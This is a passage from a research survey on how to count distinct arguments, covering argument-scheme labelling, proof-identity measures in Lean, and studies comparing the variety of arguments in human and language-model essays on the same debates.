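The third column of the first table shows another difficulty, which is that the same argument can fit more than one pattern. A1 cites the suffering that factory farming causes, so it is natural to call it an argument from consequences. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) labels an argument from a debate about whether everyone should be vegan an "argument from action", which would be a third option. If one labeller put A1 under consequences and another put its paraphrase, A2, under verbal classification, A2 would seem to introduce a new pattern.

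Analogy is also hard to separate from rule application. The material that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues used includes an argument that OpenAI models wrote as an example of analogy. The argument is that abortion is wrong because killing human beings is wrong and abortion ends a developing human being. It fits rule application at least as well, because the text treats abortion as an instance of killing and not just as something similar.

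The two classifications can also differ on the same text. Clinton argued that people on the terrorist watch list should not be able to buy guns, because anyone too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy a gun. Visser and colleagues' annotators labelled this argument practical reasoning from analogy in Walton's system but a predicate argument in Wagemans's, where the analogy in A5 is a subject argument.

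One remedy is to allow several labels per text. The system in *R-Debater* (2025) records every scheme that appears in a debate contribution, with a short reason for each. Labellers could then give A1 both the consequences and verbal classification labels. But A4 would get the same two labels, so the labels would still not distinguish it from A1.

### How well people and models label schemes

Visser and colleagues had two trained annotators work through a tree of yes-or-no questions. On about 50 arguments that both labelled with Walton's schemes, their agreement was 0.723 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on Wagemans's types was 0.689. They could disagree even about straightforward cases. When Clinton proposed raising taxes on the wealthy so that they pay their fair share, one annotator labelled the argument practical reasoning,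 which is about goals, and the other labelled it argument from values.

Annotators agreed less in other studies. In *Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue*, Ruiz-Dolz, Kikteva and Lawrence (2025) labelled arguments from a BBC political debate programme with 24 schemes. Two experts had a kappa of 0.39, and only 441 of the initial 891 arguments ended up with a scheme. Visser and colleagues also cite a study of another classification, in which barely trained annotators reached 0.1, rising to 0.307 after more training and better guidelines. Some arguments have no suitable label. According to *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016), Walton found that 37.1% of a collection of political arguments fitted none of the fourteen schemes chosen for the study.

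Language models have had mixed results in identifying argument schemes. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tested seven models on sorting 686 arguments from the debating website Kialo into seven schemes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently performed best, and the researchers judged the larger models satisfactory and the smaller ones poor. Adding the steps of Visser and colleagues' decision key to the instructions did not meaningfully improve the results. *Multi-Class versus Means-End* (2025) found that trained models scored slightly lower when they followed a decision tree than when they chose a scheme directly. However, the tree shows which question causes the errors.

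In 2026, Ajjour and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 averaged an F1 of 0.56 across five tasks about reasoning in arguments. One task was labelling argument schemes. The others covered fallacies, personal attacks and the choice of a warrant, so the average is only a rough guide to how well the model labels schemes. Asking the model to think step by step lowered the average to 0.47. Stronger models now exist and may do better, but they would be scored against labels that experts often disagree about.

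Generated arguments could be easier to label than spoken ones. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues found that a model trained on textbook-style arguments did poorly on the BBC debates, where speakers leave out premises, and that a small amount of training on real debates helped. A language model asked for an argument will often write one closer to the textbook style.

Errors matter more for a count than for a single label. Suppose a labeller that is right 80% of the time receives a thousand paraphrases of A1. It will assign the wrong scheme to about 200, and if those mistakes are spread over the catalogue, the set will appear to contain dozens of patterns. A researcher could reduce this inflation by ignoring schemes with few texts, but that would also remove any pattern the model actually used only once.

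### Comparing arguments by their objections

One way to compare arguments, based on critical questions, is by what would defeat them. This avoids having to name the pattern of inference. The rule proposed earlier groups two texts together when every serious objection to one is also a serious objection to the other. The table applies this rule to A1, A4 and A5, using four objections.

| Objection | A1 | A4 | A5 |
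|---|---|---|---|
| Animals have no moral status | Defeats | – | Defeats |
| Taste is a good enough reason | Defeats | Defeats | – |
| Farms contribute little to deadly resistant infections | – | Defeats | – |
| Pigs and dogs differ in a way that matters morally | – | – | Defeats |

The objection about moral status defeats A5. Anyone who accepts the objection must either deny that the treatment of dogs would be wrong or attribute the wrong to something else, such as the feelings of dog owners. That other explanation would be a relevant difference between dogs and pigs.

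No two columns match, so the rule counts three arguments. A2 would belong in A1's group because their columns would be the same. A6 would form a fourth group, because it fails if a purchase can be wrong even when it makes no difference. This gives the working count of four, or five if A3's chicken is a premise.

Turning the table into a similarity score works less well, because the score depends on how finely someone divides the objections. A1 shares one of three objections with A4 and one of three with A5, so the two are tied again. If we divide the objection about moral status into "animals cannot suffer" and "animal suffering does not matter morally", A1 shares two of four objections with A5 and only one of four with A4. Counting premises has the same weakness. The grouping is more stable, since A1, A4 and A5 stay apart under either division.

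Objections can target a premise, the step from the premises or the conclusion. Objections to the conclusion can't distinguish arguments that share it, since a good argument that buying meat is permissible counts equally against A1, A2, A3, A4 and A5. This limits what the formal theory of attacks between arguments, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, can contribute. *TRACE* (2026) summarises the theory's question as which arguments in a set are acceptable in the end, given a record of which attack which. If opposite conclusions are the only attacks recorded among the six texts, A6 attacks the other five and they all attack A6. A1 to A5 then have identical positions in the network and would count as equivalent, so separating them requires objections from outside the set.

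Critical questions can supply some of these objections, but only after someone fills in the details. The general questions for verbal classification are the same for A1 and A4, but they differ once the critic asks whether factory farming causes suffering or breeds deadly bacteria. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* gives an example from the vegan debate. Its "argument from action" has 16 critical questions, and a second argument from the debate answers one of them, which makes it a counter-argument to the first.

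A language model could apply a fixed list of objections to a large set of texts. Thirty objections and a thousand texts would require 30,000 judgements, far fewer than comparing every premise would take. Existing systems use critical questions for other purposes. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a test in which a model must answer the critical questions for its own moral argument, and *TRACE* scores the share of applicable questions that have an answer. Both assess one argument at a time. Using the same questions to count arguments would require a check that the judge can identify when an objection defeats a text, not just when the two share a topic, such as pigs.

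The count would depend on which objections are on the list. If nobody thought of an objection that separates two arguments, the method would count them as one, and an objection that depends on a minor detail would make it count a paraphrase as a new argument. If people write the objections, they can at least publish the list before seeing the generated texts.

### When two proofs are the same

Much of the difficulty so far arises because writers leave premises and steps unstated. Formal proofs avoid this because they state them all, and logicians have studied for decades when two such proofs are the same. According to *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026), David Hilbert drafted a 24th problem for his 1900 list of mathematical problems but left it out. The problem was to determine when one proof is simpler than another and, in effect, when two proofs are the same.

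Došen's *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality* compares two answers from around 1970 to the question of when two proofs are the same. Dag Prawitz, who credited the idea to Per Martin-Löf, proposed that two proofs are the same if you can turn one into the other by removing or adding detours. A proof takes a detour if, for example, it combines "it is raining" and "it is cold" into "it is raining and it is cold", then immediately extracts "it is cold" again. A proof with no detours is in normal form. In well-behaved systems, two proofs are the same by this criterion exactly when they have the same normal form.

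The other answer, which Došen traces to Joachim Lambek, compares how far each proof can be generalised. From "p and p", one can conclude p by taking either the first p or the second. If we replace the second p with q, the first proof concludes p from "p and q", while the second concludes q. The proofs differ in generality, so they count as different even though they originally had the same premise and conclusion.

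The two answers agree only for limited parts of logic. Došen considers the normal-form criterion successful for intuitionistic logic, which does not accept every classical proof by contradiction, but much less so for classical logic, where the generality criterion seems more promising. Experts can therefore disagree about whether two proofs are the same even when both are fully written out. Both criteria are also strict about premises, so neither could treat A1 and A4 as the same proof. Neither measures how much two different proofs differ.

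### Nineteen measures and five proofs

Nikolaou replaced the yes-or-no question with one about distance, partly because AI systems now produce mathematics faster than people can read it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 721 machine-generated manuscripts sorted into 373 families. Someone has to decide how many different ideas the manuscripts contain, just as they would with a thousand moral arguments.

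The first experiment used five formal proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Three are versions of Euclid's proof. The first version supposes that a finite list contains every prime. If so, the smallest prime factor of the product of the listed primes plus 1 must be on the list. That factor divides both the product and the product plus 1, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible. The second version first proves that every finite list misses a prime and then concludes that there are infinitely many. The third breaks one step into smaller ones.

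The fourth proof, from Christian Goldbach in 1730, uses the Fermat numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on. No two of them share a prime factor, so infinitely many Fermat numbers require infinitely many primes. The fifth proof, from Hillel Furstenberg in 1955, uses topology. It defines certain sets of integers as open so that every non-empty open set is infinite. If there were finitely many primes, the set containing only 1 and −1 would be open, which is impossible because it is finite.

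Nikolaou expected the reorganised version of Euclid's proof to be closest to the original, then the Fermat proof, then Furstenberg's. The table shows one or two of the 19 measures from each of six families. A similarity of 1 means no difference on that measure.

| What the measure compares with Euclid's proof | Family | Euclid reorganised | Fermat numbers | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal text as written | Syntactic | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
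| Formal text in normal form | Syntactic | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Links between the theorem and the lemmas | Structural | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Everything the proof depends on | Dependency and resource | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| The prime that the proof produces | Semantic | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Informal texts, by how well they compress together | Information-theoretic | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| How loose a standard of sameness must be to match them | Higher-categorical | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

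A lemma is a smaller result used in a proof. The first row shows the problem with self-BLEU again, because reorganising Euclid's proof changed the text about as much as replacing the argument did. Comparing normal forms matched the reorganised version to the original, but it placed Furstenberg's proof slightly closer to Euclid's than the Fermat proof was.

Most structural and dependency measures gave the expected order. The exceptions were a structural measure of which assumptions each proof uses and a dependency measure of how strong each proof's logical foundations are. Neither distinguished the Fermat proof from Euclid's.

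Ordering three pairs correctly is an easy test, though. A random ranking would succeed one time in six, and even a measure that compared only the normal forms' lengths passed. Nikolaou also chose the expected order personally, and has prepared a survey that would ask mathematicians to rate pairs of proofs.

The semantic measures treat each proof that there are infinitely many primes as a procedure that takes a finite list of primes and returns a prime missing from it. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, Euclid's proof returns 211, which is the product plus 1. Furstenberg's also returns 211, while the Fermat proof returns 17. Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs gave the same prime for all 1,024 lists tested. This supports the mathematician Idris Mercer's earlier observation that Furstenberg's proof is Euclid's in disguise.

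That agreement depends on a choice in Furstenberg's proof, where one step needs a large element of an open set but doesn't specify which. Nikolaou's program took the first suitable element. When it took the second, the proof's answer for the list 2, 3 changed from 7 to 13, and its similarity to Euclid's proof fell from 1 to 0. Filling a gap in an argument can therefore change the comparison, as it did when a model supplied missing premises for A1 and A2.

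Splitting a step into smaller ones also distorted the scores. The version of Euclid's proof with one step split up had a similarity to the original of 0.78 by normal form and only 0.43 by links to lemmas. A reader would call it the same proof with more detail, just as the three-step version of A1 gives no new reason.

### A second test in Lean

Nikolaou repeated the experiment in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, using its large shared library, Mathlib. The test covered 19 proofs of three theorems: the infinitude of primes, the irrationality of √2, and a formula for the sum of consecutive whole numbers. For all three theorems, five of 18 measures put the group averages in the expected order, with rewritten versions the most similar and dissimilar proofs the least. Measured by what the proofs depend on, similarity averaged 1.00 for rewritten versions, 0.66 for similar proofs and 0.45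 for dissimilar ones.

Some individual comparisons reverse the pattern in the averages. One proof of the infinitude of primes cites a library theorem whose own proof uses an argument much like Euclid's. Yet its dependency similarity to Euclid's proof was 0.66, lower than the 0.70 for Furstenberg's proof and the 0.88 for the Fermat proof. By this measure, a proof that cites a theorem for its main idea looks unlike one that spells the idea out. The same could happen to a text that says Peter Singer's argument shows meat-eating to be wrong but doesn't give the argument.

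In this test, no rewritten version had the same normal form as its original. Lean users write commands that generate many of the detailed steps, and small changes to the commands produced different steps. Prawitz's criterion was therefore too strict for proofs as people write them in Lean. Lean's own rule is much looser. It treats any two proofs of the same statement as identical, which is close to Copi's rule of counting arguments by their conclusions.

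Tracing dependencies also showed that one apparently separate proof was not independent. It derives the infinitude of primes from the fact that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, taken over all primes, grows without limit. Mathlib's proof of that fact relies, nine steps further back, on the infinitude of primes. The library had already proved the infinitude of primes by Euclid's method, so the argument is not circular, but the new proof depends on the old one through a long chain of results. None of the distance measures singled this out. Nikolaou found it by searching for library results that already imply the theorem.

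### Profiles instead of one number

Nikolaou proposes reporting a profile because the measures disagree in informative ways. The profile would give the strictest level at which two proofs match, such as the same normal form or the same cited results, and the distance between them within that level. It would also cover subject area, what the proofs compute, how much they depend on, and whether they are independent of each other. For Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs, it would show that they compute the same prime but use very different concepts, which an average would obscure.

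A profile can also distinguish A4 from A5. Both have the same conclusion as A1 and share one of five premises with it, but only A4 has the same pattern of inference. We can see that both differ from A1 without deciding which is farther from it. To count arguments, however, we still have to decide which differences are enough to make a new one.

Nikolaou warns that any measure used as a target will be exploited. A score that changes when symbols are renamed rewards renaming, and one that depends on step size rewards splitting lemmas. As a safeguard, Nikolaou proposes counting a proof as new only if it differs at several levels at once. This would make cheating harder, as would the separate judge that exposed surface variety in mathematical training. But it would also exclude A4 if a new pattern of inference were one of the requirements.

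Dependency measures were the most successful in both experiments, but they are the hardest to transfer to informal arguments. In Mathlib each result has one name, so a program can check whether two proofs use the same result. Moral arguments have no agreed library, so the premise "paying for severe suffering is wrong without a good reason" has no standard name, and it appears in different words in A2. Researchers could build a small library for a single question by labelling each premise and recording what it depends on, but they would have to judge which premises match.

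Nikolaou lists several desirable properties for a measure, one of which is that it can be used on proofs as mathematicians ordinarily write them. In the first experiment, only the measure that compresses informal texts fully met this condition. It scored the reorganised version of Euclid's proof at 0.306 and the Fermat proof at 0.304.

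## Essays by people and by models on the same debates

Ordinary essays don't label their premises, so a program has to find the arguments before it can compare them. Kim and colleagues had a language model reduce each essay to one-sentence claims and judge which claims matched. Their June 2026 study appears to be the largest to compare generated texts by argument instead of by wording or embedding.

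The human essays come from two series in which several writers answered the same question. The study uses 1,039 short responses that the New York Times invited for 195 Room for Debate discussions, and 448 longer replies that the magazine Boston Review commissioned for 61 forums. Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. Some prompts gave only the question and basic instructions. Others asked for as many essays as the debate had human writers, with stances, central claims and supporting arguments as varied as possible. A third kind of prompt described one contributor's main argument, background and tone, and asked for the essay that person would write.

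### From essays to matching claims

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, summarized each essay's main argument in one sentence and listed its supporting arguments, one sentence each. The main argument is the overall claim the essay defends, and the supporting arguments are the reasons, evidence and qualifications behind it. One of the researchers checked the results for 30 human essays and found every extracted claim in the text and no important supporting argument missing.

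A main argument in this sense is a position, and it may leave out the premises. If the model wrote only "buying factory-farmed meat is wrong" for each of A1 to A5, all five would share a main argument, as they do under Copi's rule. If the model added "because factory farming breeds deadly bacteria" for A4, A4's main argument could count as different. The supporting arguments are closer to premises, so they are better evidence of reasoning.

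The same model then compared pairs of claims from the same debate and gave each pair one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning for two main arguments | Counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Same position in different words | Yes |
| Strong overlap | Same core claim, with additions in at least one | Yes |
| Weak overlap | Same side, but different central reasons or proposals | No |
| Different | Nothing in common beyond the question | No |

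Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments to test this scale. They chose the same label for 72 pairs (kappa 0.61). They agreed on whether the arguments matched for 90 pairs (kappa 0.80), and the model agreed with each of them on 93. People and the model can therefore judge fairly consistently whether two arguments match, but the exact labels are less reliable.

### The unique rate

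Kim and colleagues summarise the matches as a unique rate. This is the share of texts in a random sample of m texts from a set that match no other text in the sample.

> unique rate = average over all texts of C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1), where n is the number of texts in the set, d is the number of other texts that match the one in question, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a

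Under the working count, A1, A2 and A3 match one another, and A4, A5 and A6 match none of the other texts. When the sample is the whole set, three of the six texts are unique, so the rate is 50%. In samples of three, each text appears with two of the other five. A1 can appear with ten different pairs, and three of those include neither A2 nor A3, so A1 is unique 30% of the time. The same is true of A2 and A3, and the other three texts are always unique, so the rate is (3 × 0.3 + 3 × 1) ÷ 6, or 65%.

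The unique rate counts only arguments that appear once, so it doesn't measure how many distinct arguments a set contains. At full size, the 50% rate corresponds to three unique texts, although the set contains four arguments. The full-size rate also ranks the two imaginary tests, each with thirty arguments in a thousand texts, in the wrong order. The balanced test scores 0% because every argument repeats, while the lopsided one scores 2.9% because 29 arguments appear once. Samples of five correct the order, giving 88% for the balanced test and 2.9% for the lopsided one. For main arguments, the study uses samples of at most five.

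In samples of two, the unique rate equals the average distance that a perfect judge would give, so it fails both requirements for a valid score in the same way. Its advantage is that it needs no grouping, which matters here because matches were often not transitive. In part of the data, when one supporting argument matched a second and the second matched a third, the first matched the third only 64% of the time.

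### Main and supporting arguments

The figures from the start of the report, 65.3% for people and 3.4% for models, are unique rates for main arguments in the newspaper debates. For the longer Boston Review essays, the rates were 78.6% for people and 18.4% for models. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, while others wrote about advertising, hand washing, cultural differences and religious purification.

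The 3.4% figure comes from comparing one representative argument per model, which Kim and colleagues picked from several of that model's essays. This lowers the rate. If all five models gave the same argument in 60% of their essays, and that argument was picked to represent each model, the rate would be 0% even though the other 40% of essays argued something else. The result shows that different companies' models tend towards the same typical answer, but not how many arguments a thousand generated essays would contain.

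The comparison of supporting arguments comes closer to counting reasons because it keeps the main argument roughly fixed. It covers 16 newspaper debates in which at least three human writers and the typical essays of all five models shared a main argument. The table gives unique rates under two rules for what counts as a match.

| Essays | Equivalent or strong overlap | Equivalent only |
|---|---|---|
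| Human writers | 41.0% | 94.9% |
| Models given only the question | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| Models asked for diversity | 22.9% | 81.0% |
| One model imitating different writers | 18.4% | 72.7% |
| Different models imitating the same writer | 6.8% | 56.4% |

Changing the rule shifts the human figure far more than changing the model or prompt shifts any other figure. About 54% of human supporting arguments have no equivalent in the sample but do have a close relative, which makes the same core point with different details. A3, which uses the example of a broiler chicken, would probably be a close relative of A1. Reporting the 94.9% as the share of new reasons would therefore count many new illustrations as new reasons.

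Some illustrations may also count as unique reasons under the looser rule. The human writers tended to give concrete supporting arguments, such as a point about flood protection that cites Hurricane Sandy, or a recommendation to use complex passwords and patch software frequently. The models more often cited unnamed research or stated a general principle. If two writers supported the same general claim with different storms, the judge might call that a weak overlap and count two unique reasons. Checking the pairs the judge labelled as weak overlaps would show how often this happens. The gap between people and models is 32 percentage points under the looser rule and 34 under the strict one, so the choice of rule makes little difference to it.

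The judge could also make the opposite mistake and match claims that make different points. In a separate test on 26 debates with two clear sides, Kim and colleagues compared essays that took opposite sides. On average, 12.7% of the supporting arguments matched in a pair of model essays, compared with 6.5% in a pair of human essays. Some of these matches were correct. An essay against breeding pedigree dogs and an essay in favour of reforming it both gave judging standards as a cause of the dogs' poor health, much as A1 and A6 share the premise that farmed animals suffer. But the judge also matched the claim that current doping tests in sport favour wealthy athletes, who can afford to hide their drug use, with the claim that allowing doping would favour wealthy nations. Both claims are about wealth, but someone could accept either and reject the other.

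### Other explanations for the gap

The same Gemini model extracted and judged the arguments, and another Gemini model wrote some of the essays. Ordinary judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap between people and models in main arguments. If the judge wrongly matched 7% of pairs, a truly unique argument in a sample of five would still look unique 75% of the time, so the measured human rate would be too low. For five identical model arguments to look unique, the judge would have to miss nearly every match. Judging errors affect supporting arguments more, because each is compared with about ten or more others. At the same error rate, only 48% of truly unique arguments would still look unique after ten comparisons. The human check of the labels covered main arguments, so the error rate for supporting arguments is unknown.

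A judge that treated the two kinds of writing differently would be a bigger problem, and there is some reason to expect this. *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared counter-arguments by people and by three models on a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. The models' texts were closer to textbook arguments, with clear justifications, and used a smaller range of words for their length. Claims from such texts may be easier to extract and match than claims from a human essay that makes its point through a story.

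The choice of human writers probably matters more. Editors invited them and had little reason to print the same answer five times. The models were not selected this way. The human rate of 65.3% therefore applies to writers chosen by editors, and five ordinary readers of the newspaper might well repeat one another more often. The prompts also told the models to engage directly with the specific issue. In the cleanliness debate, one human writer argued instead that rigid control of suburban life is futile because peace comes from accepting life's messiness. A model that followed its instructions would be less likely to answer that way.

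The models' memory of the published debates is a less likely explanation. In the six most recent Boston Review forums, some of which appeared after the models' training data ended, 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'.

### Variety, coverage and novelty

Asking for diversity raised the models' unique rates considerably, but by varying amounts. Within each model's own set of essays, the rate was 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. The human rate on this comparison, which uses every writer in each debate, was 61.9%. By this score, Gemini's essays were more varied than the human ones.

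Kim and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of the distinct main arguments made by humans in a debate that a model's essays matched. Coverage ranged from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini. GPT had the lowest unique rate of the five models but covered at least as many human arguments as Claude, so variety and coverage are evidently different properties. In debates with two clear sides, 49.6% of the models' varied essays and 49.7% of the human essays supported the proposition, so counting sides would not have revealed the shortfall either.

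Each model covered about half of the human arguments, which is more than the other human writers would have covered. Since 61.9% of human arguments were unique, a given writer's argument appeared elsewhere in the human set only 38% of the time. A model's set of about the same size matched more, even though editors had not chosen its essays to resemble the human ones. The number of essays also limits coverage, and each model wrote only about five per debate, roughly the number of human writers. Together, the five models covered 73.9% of the human arguments, including 98.1% of those that several writers had made but only 67.8% of those that one writer had made.

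Novelty is a third property. Depending on the model, 47.6% to 60.3% of the varied main arguments had a human counterpart in the newspaper debates. The rest are not necessarily new, because the reference set contains only a few essays per debate and lacks some of the first arguments most people would think of. In a debate about corporate funding of science, all five models argued for cutting the funding sharply to prevent profit from distorting research, and none of the four human writers did. In a debate about salt shakers in restaurants, three models argued for removing them to reduce people's salt intake, and none of the six human writers did.

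Such arguments come partly from the prompt, which asked for essays that varied as much as possible in stance and central claim. A model may have taken a position only because its other essays had already covered the rest. An essay written for that reason doesn't show what the model would argue without the prompt, but for someone collecting reasons, an argument's origin matters less than whether it needs its own reply. On whether veganism is good for everyone, all five models argued that it cannot be until plant-based food is affordable and accessible to all, which none of the six human writers had said. This argument is familiar, but it is a different reason from those the human writers gave. Evidence that vegan diets are healthy would answer several of the human arguments but not this one.

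Novelty relative to the human writers also does not measure variety among the models. In the debate on what happens when Silicon Valley shapes Washington, each of the five models produced an essay arguing that technology workers are needed to fix failing public services. No human writer in the debate had made this argument, but a reader who had seen one model's version would learn little from the other four. The study does not rate the quality of these arguments.

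### Lists of key points

A coverage score is only as good as the list of arguments it uses. Researchers in key point analysis have worked with such lists for several years. They aim to summarise a large collection of arguments as a short list of key points, with the number of arguments that make each one. A system has to write the key points and then match every argument to them.

Automated systems have had trouble with rarely made arguments from early on. In *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization*, Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of ChatGPT and some specialised systems on three collections. Most systems matched arguments less accurately when tested only on the key points with the fewest arguments, and ChatGPT got worse on all three collections. One specialised system was almost unaffected on a collection it had been trained on. The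 rare arguments were worth finding because, in comments from a Dutch team's citizen consultation on COVID-19 policy, 64% of the noun phrases in them did not appear in the common arguments. The builders of the field's standard collection had removed key points with few matching arguments, so a system could score well on it without finding any rare ones.

The standard collection has other faults. An expert wrote its key points without seeing the arguments. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) asked people to recheck the collection's test set, which covers three topics. The annotators judged that only 68% of the arguments matched to a key point shared its reasoning, compared with 86% when a language model produced the key points and groups. They could remove nearly half of the original key points without losing an idea. On one topic, they also reread the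 arguments labelled as matching no key point and agreed with the label for only a third. These faults are too large to ignore, although the figures come from few people, with a single annotator for each topic in the first test.

Lists that repeat the same idea distort coverage scores. One list for mandatory child vaccination has five key points: vaccines are effective, they save lives, they protect others, they stop disease spreading, and children should not suffer from preventable diseases. An annotator merged the first four into "saving lives" and kept the fifth. A model that argued only that vaccines save lives could get credit for four of the five key points, or 80% coverage, despite covering only one of the two ideas.

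The annotator's shorter list is debatable as well. Some people think parents may take risks with their own children's health but not with other people's health. They would reject a vaccine mandate justified by saving the vaccinated child but accept one justified by protecting others. Under the rule that separates arguments with different objections, these are two reasons, and the merged list loses one. So the finding that half of the key points were redundant depends on how we decide whether two arguments are the same, as does the count for A1 to A6.

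*Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues, 2025) reports coverage and redundancy separately, because a system can reach high coverage by producing many versions of every point. Coverage is the share of reference points that the generated list includes. Uniqueness, which falls as redundancy rises, is the number of different statements divided by the length of the list.

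| Generated set | Coverage | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| A1, A4, A5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

Coverage shows that the second set lacks A6, which no score calculated within a set can show. When four experts scored real summaries this way, their scores correlated at about 0.70 for coverage and 0.72 for redundancy. An LLM judge's scores correlated with theirs at up to 0.77 for coverage and 0.85 for redundancy, so the method can work on a larger scale if the reference list is good.

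Another coverage score avoids explicit matching but still depends on wording. *DEBATEQA* (2024), by Xu, Qi and colleagues, pairs 2,941 debatable questions with several partial answers, each giving one point of view. Its score measures how easily a language model can predict the text of each partial answer after reading the answer under test, so an answer that gave the right reason in unexpected words could score worse. The partial answers also overlap. For a question about birth order, one denies any meaningful effect on the five broad personality traits, and another denies an effect on four of them.

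### Moral considerations and values

Models look more capable in a study with a larger reference list. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written scoring lists of 10 to 30 criteria. Most criteria name a consideration or step that a good analysis should include. On 100 dilemmas, three leading models' ordinary answers satisfied 68% to 72% of the philosophers' criteria. When the same models wrote their own scoring lists, the lists covered 84% to 89%. Models can evidently list many considerations that they leave out of an essay. Coverage of about half from five essays, each with one main argument, is therefore weak evidence of how many arguments a model could list if asked.

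The high coverage calls for some caution because much weaker models did about as well. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 86%, a higher share than one of the three leading models did. Listing moral considerations may be easy, or the judge may have accepted general criteria as matches for specific ones.

Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also found 5,748 criteria that only the models had written and 2,542 that only the philosophers had, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. The ratio is much smaller for criteria that name a reason for or against an action.

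| Kind of criterion | Only in the philosophers' lists | Only in the models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Humility about what one knows | 285 | 829 |

The first three kinds total 1,330 for the philosophers and 1,448 for the models, a ratio of about 1.1 to 1. Most of the models' lead comes from advice such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, or suggesting practical steps. That advice may improve an analysis, but it gives no new reason for a verdict. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that it may not count as a substantive moral consideration. They also warn that embedding similarity, which they used alongside an LLM judge to find the unmatched criteria, is insensitive to moral content.

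When nobody asks for a list, models seem to draw on a narrow range of moral ideas. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected people's explanations of their verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit and had models write the same number of explanations. They sorted the values in these explanations into 60 kinds. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Giving the models samples of the values people had used for similar topics lowered the top ten's share of the models' mentions to 51.3%.

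A count of values is coarser than a count of arguments. A1 and A4 could both appeal to well-being, even though one is about animals and the other is about people with untreatable infections. But essays that appeal to different values usually give different reasons, so a collapse onto ten values may mean that the reasons vary less too. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found a similar pattern with an even coarser scale, Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The explanations of 13 models clustered in the two highest stages, where people appeal to social contracts and universal principles, and varied far less from one dilemma to the next than people's do.

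### Paragraph order and evaluators' preferences

Kim and colleagues also compared the structure of the essays. In the newspaper debates, a human paragraph that supported the main claim was followed by another supporting paragraph 50.5% of the time and by a proposal for action 12.3% of the time. For models given only the question, the figures were 36.0% and 29.4%. The models also opened more often with a direct statement of their position. Prompting the models for diversity changed this structure only slightly.

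The evidence for these patterns is weaker than that for arguments. Two people who labelled the role of each paragraph agreed on 54% of paragraphs, and the model's labels matched their final labels on 51%. One pattern also reversed between collections. Human writers followed one rebuttal with another more often than models did in the newspaper debates, but less often in Boston Review. Even a reliable difference in order would be a difference in framing, because A1's argument would be the same if A1 began with its conclusion.

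In the last experiment, Kim and colleagues tested six of the automatic evaluators that developers use to rate texts. These included reward models, which learn from human preferences and supply the training signal for other models. The experiment compared essays whose main argument appeared elsewhere in the debate with essays whose main argument was unique. All six evaluators rated essays with the common arguments higher, in 59% to 75% of debates for human essays and 62% to 72% for model essays. One of these twelve results could be due to chance. When a human essay and a model's essay made the same main argument, five of the evaluators rated the model's essay higher in at least 89% of debates. The sixth, which was trained on preferences about creative writing, showed no clear tendency either way.

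Common arguments may be common because they are good or because they answer the question more directly, and the experiment can't separate these explanations from a dislike of unusual arguments. In each case, someone who generated a thousand arguments and kept the hundred with the highest ratings would probably lose rare arguments faster than common ones. Training on such ratings could have a similar effect, though the study did not train any models to find out. Researchers who filter by quality should therefore measure coverage before and after the filter, and read some of the rare arguments it removed.
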